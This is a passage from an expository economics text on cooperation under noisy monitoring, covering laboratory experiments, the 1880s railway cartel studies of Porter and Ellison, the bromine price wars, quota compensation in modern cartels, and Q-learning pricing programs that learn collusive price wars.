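| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Even a little noise lowered payoffs in the 2009 experiment, but here public noise raised overall cooperation. One possible reason is that each signal here was about a particular player, so a bad signal about one didn't cast suspicion on the other.

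Private signals did no measurable harm relative to perfect monitoring, which is surprising because the known equilibria with private signals require finely adjusted randomization. The differences in strategy shares are less certain than they appear in the table. For instance, the rise in the share of lenient strategies from 33% to 51% isn't statistically significant, although behaviour after a first bad signal also suggests more leniency.

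One strategy resembles the running balance that patient partners can keep, except that each player scores the other privately. The score starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad one, but stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the score isn't negative. About 11% of participants used this rule under public monitoring and 20% under private monitoring.

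Aoyagi and colleagues also compared behaviour with the simplest belief-free equilibrium, in which each player reacts to the latest signal just strongly enough to keep the other indifferent. Let g be the gain from defecting, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and let ε be the error rate. If a bad signal lowers the chance of cooperation by r, indifference requires

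g = δ × (1−2ε) × r × (1+g).

Belief-free play requires a stronger reaction to noisier signals, because defecting changes the signal less often. With g = 0.36, the predicted strength of reaction, r, is 0.29 under perfect monitoring and 0.37 with noisy signals, whether public or private. The estimates were 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 with public signals and 0.30 with private ones, so people reacted less strongly when signals were noisy. But the order was closer to the prediction in the second round alone, so the results are only weak evidence against belief-free play.

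In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that the change in strategies softens the effect of noise on efficiency.

### Better evidence, harsher punishment

If players are lenient because they are in doubt, better evidence should make them less lenient. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested this with 136 participants, a δ of 0.8 and public signals that were wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, errors were independent. In the other, two players who chose the same action always received identical signals, whether right or wrong. If their actions differed, the signals were independent and so differed 68% of the time.

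Two different signals therefore meant that exactly one player had defected. Players can cooperate until the signals differ and then defect forever, and false alarms never trigger the punishment. This strategy is an equilibrium for δ of at least 0.54. With independent signals, ordinary permanent punishment requires a δ of at least 0.81, just above the value in the experiment, so Bao and colleagues expected more cooperation with correlated signals.

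The result was 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. Participants understood why the correlation mattered, since an estimated 56% used strategies based on whether the signals matched. With independent signals, 76% cooperated regardless of the signals they saw.

Among players who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves, 79% cooperated again when errors were independent, but only 33% when errors were correlated. Some participants did defect, and when errors were correlated, their partners had proof and punished them. Cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with correlated errors and by 9 with independent errors.

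All participants could chat before each game, which may have made them unusually trusting. The correlation also allowed an equilibrium with no wasteful punishment, but only for pairs in which nobody defects.

### Slower moves and delayed news

Theory suggests that players with noisy signals can benefit from moving less often or from seeing their signals late. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested the first idea with two firms that chose quantities and saw a noisy price. The firms could change their output every period, every second period or every third. The experimenters chose the parameters so that collusion was an equilibrium only when firms could change output every second period.

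Without communication, participants chose the collusive quantity 28%, 24% and 23% of the time in the three timing conditions, and the differences weren't significant. When they could chat at the start of each game, collusion was much more common and was highest in the middle condition, as predicted. Timing had an effect only when participants could agree on a plan, and that effect was small compared with that of communication.

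Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, tested the effect of delaying players' signals. They brought the discount factor δ unusually close to 1 by making each period last 0.15 seconds and ending the game with probability 1/700 after each one. Mutual cooperation gave each player 15 points per period, and mutual defection gave each 2. A lone defector got 20 and the partner nothing. The chance of a good signal was 3/4 if both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. With these payoffs and probabilities, the average payoff in any public equilibrium is at most 10. If players see their signals only at the end of each block of 100 periods, equilibria with average payoffs above 14.5 become possible.

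Delay lowered cooperation from about 56% to 46% and the average payoff from 9.9 to 8.6. Letting participants announce how often they would cooperate, and how they would respond to the signal, raised both. With announcements and no delay, they earned about 11.3, significantly more than the public-equilibrium limit. People can't react within 0.15 seconds, and slow reactions can in theory have the same benefit as delay, but results were similar when periods lasted one second.

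Much of the harm from delay was already present in participants' opening choices, so punishments that went wrong later can't explain all of it. The equilibrium with sealed signals still exists in this game, but participants had to discover it themselves, with less feedback than they would otherwise have had. The experiment didn't test whether the strategy would work if someone explained it to both players, and a failure to find it doesn't show that it wouldn't.

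## Price wars in real cartels and in simulated markets

Laboratory participants rarely used anything like Green and Porter's timed price war. Real firms have more at stake and years to learn, but they usually hide what they do, so economists rely on the few cartels that left good records. The best known carried grain from Chicago to the American East Coast in the 1880s, when cartels were still legal.

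### High and low freight rates, 1880–1886

The cartel, called the Joint Executive Committee, had three to five member railways. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official rate each week. Employees counted the wagons leaving Chicago, so each member knew how much grain the others carried, but not whether a rival had secretly charged a customer less than the official rate. The sign of possible cheating was therefore unusually heavy traffic. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms see the price but not each other's quantities.

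Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railways had switched between collusion and price wars, or whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain the rates. As Ellison (2022) explains in a lecture, Porter used 328 weeks of data and two equations, one for shippers' demand and one for the railways' pricing. When the Great Lakes were free of ice, ships took some of the grain. This changed the demand for rail transport but not how the railways priced a given amount of traffic, so it helped Porter estimate the pricing equation. A price war changed the rates but not how much grain shippers would send at a given rate, which helped him estimate the demand equation.

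He identified the price wars in two ways. He first took their dates from press reports. He then inferred them from the figures alone, by assuming that each week followed either a collusive or a competitive pricing rule and finding the combination that made the data most likely. The second method explained 86% of the variation in rates, compared with 32% for the first. It requires an assumption about the shape of the random errors, because two pricing rules with small errors can otherwise look the same as one rule with large errors.

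The second method gives an average grain rate of 28 cents per 100 pounds in collusive weeks and 16 cents in price wars. After allowing for cost and traffic, collusion raised the rate by about 72%. The rate fell from 35 cents to 16 cents at the start of the first war, and Ellison points out that the cost of carrying grain can't have halved in a week.

The two methods disagree about many individual weeks. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, list the number of collusive weeks in each year:

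| Year | Weeks in the data | Collusive, by press reports | Collusive, by Porter's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

Both methods place most of the price warfare in 1881, 1884 and 1885. Mariuzzo and Walsh also found a separate record, in an 1893 Senate report, of the cartel keeping to the recommended rate in 251 weeks. That is close to Porter's total and supports his decision not to rely on the press.

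### What started the railway wars

Porter treated each week's regime as independent of the last in his estimates, so he couldn't test whether price wars followed suspicious signals and lasted for continuous periods, as they do in Green and Porter's model. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, let the chance of a price war depend on the previous week's regime and on signs of cheating. He also accounted for the tendency of unusually high or low demand to persist from one week to the next.

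The two studies agree that the railways switched between two kinds of pricing, but they differ on how well the cartel did when it colluded:

| | Porter | Ellison |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in rates from collusion | 72% | about 80% |
| Fall in traffic when the rate rises by 1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Collusive markup (0 = price at cost, 1 = monopoly) | about 0.34 | about 0.85 |

The last row assumes that rates fell to cost during price wars, and Porter's figure there comes from applying Ellison's formula to Porter's estimates. A markup of 0.34 is about the markup three equal firms would have if they chose quantities without colluding. Porter's estimate of demand was also puzzling, because a cartel that loses only 0.8% of its traffic when it raises the rate by 1% would earn more by charging more. Ellison's estimates remove this puzzle and suggest that the cartel priced slightly below the monopoly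 level, as is optimal in Porter's theory of trigger prices.

Ellison's estimates also show that wars usually persisted from one week to the next. A collusive week had about a 2.7% chance of being followed by a week of war, and a week of war had about a 6.9% chance of being followed by a return to collusion. Collusion therefore lasted about 38 weeks on average and a war about 14, which gives roughly one war a year, as in Green and Porter's illustration.

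The evidence on what triggered price wars is weaker. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total traffic had been unusually heavy. Both effects were only marginally significant, and Ellison judges them too small to deter cheating. A railway that undercut the official rate would have gained a good deal of traffic while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points.

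Ellison offers two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, in which case the railways had reason to cheat. Or Fink may have used a better signal that Ellison's variables capture only roughly, which would make the measured effect too small. The data contain only 8 to 11 wars, too few to tell which explanation is right. The recorded rates are also the official ones, so a war may have begun before it appears in them.

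Ellison found some evidence of cheating in weeks when traffic was suspiciously heavy for the official rate. Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium, so his evidence favours the view that Fink's punishments were too weak.

Mariuzzo and Walsh looked for triggers outside the cartel by comparing New York grain prices with futures-market predictions. They found that unexpected price movements set off the cartel's unstable periods, whereas unusual market shares did not. This fits the idea of a false alarm, since no railway had caused the shock, but a shock that upsets everyone's plans may also start a quarrel about the terms of the agreement. They also found that the cartel charged a higher markup in seasons when it expected demand to grow and a lower one when it expected a slump, so some of the movement in rates was unrelated to punishment.

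Other economists explain the railway price wars without false alarms. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model a cartel that expects to lose traffic when the lakes open to shipping. In their simplified case, where the loss is permanent, the railways can't sustain the joint monopoly rate even before the loss occurs. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the wars to debt, which makes firms care more about income today. It compares the railways with the express companies of the same period, which were creditors and whose cartel never broke down.

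### Six price wars in bromine

Prices and quantities alone can't show why a war began. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, turned to letters, contracts and trade reports from the makers of bromine, a chemical used in sedatives and dyes. American and German producers colluded for most of the period from 1885 to 1914, with six interruptions:

| Price war | How it began | Levenstein's classification | Total fall in price | Length in weeks |
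|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | Germans sold in America to push American firms out of Europe | Bargaining | 6% | 22 |
| 1888 | Germans believed Americans were exporting to Europe | Monitoring | 4% | 12 |
| 1891–92 | Contracts expired and the parties disputed new terms | Bargaining | 39% | 82 |
| 1902 | Dow, a low-cost newcomer, signed with new distributors | Monitoring | 43% | 6 |
| 1903 | Dow tried to raise the price and others refused | Bargaining | 0% | 21 |
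| 1905–08 | Germans retaliated after Dow entered Europe | Bargaining | 57% | 201 |

The price war of 1888 comes closest to Green and Porter's model. The Germans thought the Americans had broken an agreement to stay out of Europe, and it is still unclear whether the Americans had. The price dropped once, stayed down for twelve weeks and then recovered.

The longest wars differed from planned punishments, which return firms to their earlier arrangement, as a reset does. In 1905, the Germans openly offered bromide in New York at half the market price because Dow was selling in Europe. Dow held its stock back from the American market and waited. The war ended in 1908 with a new agreement that paid Dow up to $32,000 a year to stay out of Europe and guaranteed it a third of sales in the rest of the world outside North America.

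Levenstein concludes that price wars caused by poor monitoring were short and mild. Her table supports "short" but not "mild". In 1902 the price fell by 43% in six weeks, although it stayed above her estimate of the price without collusion. Two such wars are too few to establish a general pattern. In a later article, *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, Levenstein (1997) finds that the bromine wars were generally milder than the optimal punishments of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, and that the severe ones were part of a bargaining process.

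The first two wars also show that similar price movements can have different causes. Both wars began with a single drop of about 5% and ended within months, so a statistical test would probably treat them alike. Only the written record shows that the Germans started the first war to win a better division of the market and the second because they suspected cheating.

This matters for the railways, where Porter and Ellison had mainly numerical data to work with. Levenstein suggests that the railway wars may have been real breakdowns of the kind Stigler described, in which heavily indebted firms undercut each other because they couldn't afford to wait. Even Fink called the arrangement a "house of cards". Yet the cartel kept rates high about three-quarters of the time, which is hard to explain if the agreement gave its members no reason to comply.

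Levenstein finds planned punishments in other industries too. In 1905, the International Paper Company cut its price sharply after its sales fell, and higher prices soon returned. She also describes open bargaining, as when Illinois Steel cut its prices in 1896 to make a cartel adopt a lower price for rails.

The bromine producers relied less on price wars as they gained experience, and instead improved their signal of cheating. Dow and a partner arranged for American purity standards to stay slightly below European ones, so that the producers could tell from a sample whether someone had sold bromide in the wrong territory.

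### Compensating firms that sold too little

Many later cartels instead required firms that exceeded their quotas to buy from other members. Lysine producers were among several groups that did this in the 1990s, and *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes similar arrangements for vitamins, citric acid and other products. The firms compared sales because prices were usually private, as each seller negotiated with industrial buyers one at a time. An executive at one lysine producer told the others that if his company got its tonnage, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for."

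In the citric acid cartel, five firms reported their sales every month, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from firms that had sold less than theirs. In 1991, the cartel decided that one member had to buy 7,000 tons from another. Cartels used this kind of compensation decades earlier. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 into a common fund for every ton above its quota and received $2 for every ton below it.

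Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, show why firms in this position need such payments. Suppose two firms divide a fixed total demand and start a price war whenever either sells more than 70% of it. A firm that cuts its price slightly raises the chance that its own share passes 70%, but lowers the chance that its rival's does. If both firms started at the same price, these two effects cancel, so the cut doesn't make a war more likely and the threat of war doesn't deter it. The same holds for any punishment that treats the firms alike, however patient they are.

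The railways weren't quite in this position, because total traffic rose when the rate fell. Unusually heavy traffic was therefore some evidence of a secret price cut, even though one railway's large share of it might have been weak grounds for punishing everyone.

Payments between the firms solve the problem. Suppose each of two firms pays the other $1 for every ton it sells. A firm that wins a ton from its rival pays $1 and gives up the $1 it would have received, so it sets its price as if its costs were $2 a ton higher. The payments cancel on average, so both firms earn more from the higher price. This is value transfer, as between the two partners who could see whose part of the project had broken.

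The difficulty is that firms report their own sales. In the example, a firm that hides a ton saves $1. Harrington and Skrzypacz deter this by making the cartel more likely to break down when total reported sales are low. Honest firms sometimes face weak demand too, so this part of the scheme destroys value. If the price without collusion is always a fixed amount above cost, their formulas imply that the firms lose this share of the extra profit:

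(n−1) × (highest demand − average demand) / average demand,

where n is the number of firms. Suppose total demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 80 to 120. Two firms lose a fifth of the gain from collusion, and five firms lose four-fifths. As with the partners' symmetric punishments, the loss doesn't depend on the discount factor.

Some cartels may be able to avoid losing profit to price wars. Harrington and Skrzypacz give an example in which two firms know the lowest level that demand can reach and start a war only if their reported sales add up to less than that. Honest firms never trigger a war. Outside auditors can also make lying harder, though the lysine producer Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from them.

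Among the theorems on noisy signals, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's better explains how these cartels policed prices, because it relies on identifying the likely offender and moving value to the others. The theorems on communication, such as Compte's, add the need for honest reports. Green and Porter's price war serves only as a threat against firms that refuse to report or pay, and even this is partly an assumption, since the cartels' documents rarely cover that case.

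The citric acid cartel's yearly settlement also resembles the reviews in Radner's model. The firms judged sales over a year, settled the difference and then started a new count. Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open why cartels settled less often than they reported. Waiting may have let overselling and underselling cancel out, reducing the number of suspicious purchases between rivals.

### Cartels that nobody caught

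Most of what economists know about modern cartels comes from the authorities that prosecuted them. Sales reports and purchases between competitors make good evidence. Firms that only watched a public price would leave much less evidence, so the known cases may overstate how common compensation is. The railway and bromine cartels are less subject to this bias because the press reported on them openly, but firms may behave differently when collusion is legal or loosely policed than when it is secret. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of cartel studies and concluded that many cartels survive, contrary to the view that cheating soon destroys them, though their survey could include only discovered cartels.

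A repeated fall in prices doesn't have to be a punishment either. Ellison describes data on 14 petrol stations in Toronto, where prices jumped, fell day by day as the stations undercut one another, and jumped again after about a week. The wholesale price didn't follow this pattern. Every station posted its price publicly, so the declines can't have been a response to hidden cheating.

### Pricing programs that learn to punish

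In a simulation, researchers can see every choice and run the same market with and without a deviation. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) let computer programs run the firms in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action earns in the long run. They had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

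In simulated markets, pricing programs learned to collude and to start a price war after a low price, whether a rival had deviated or demand had been weak, as in the theory. The wars also ended, but unlike Green and Porter's, they were harshest at first and then faded. The programs needed a long time to learn this in an unchanging market, and real firms would have to learn while costs, demand and competitors kept changing.
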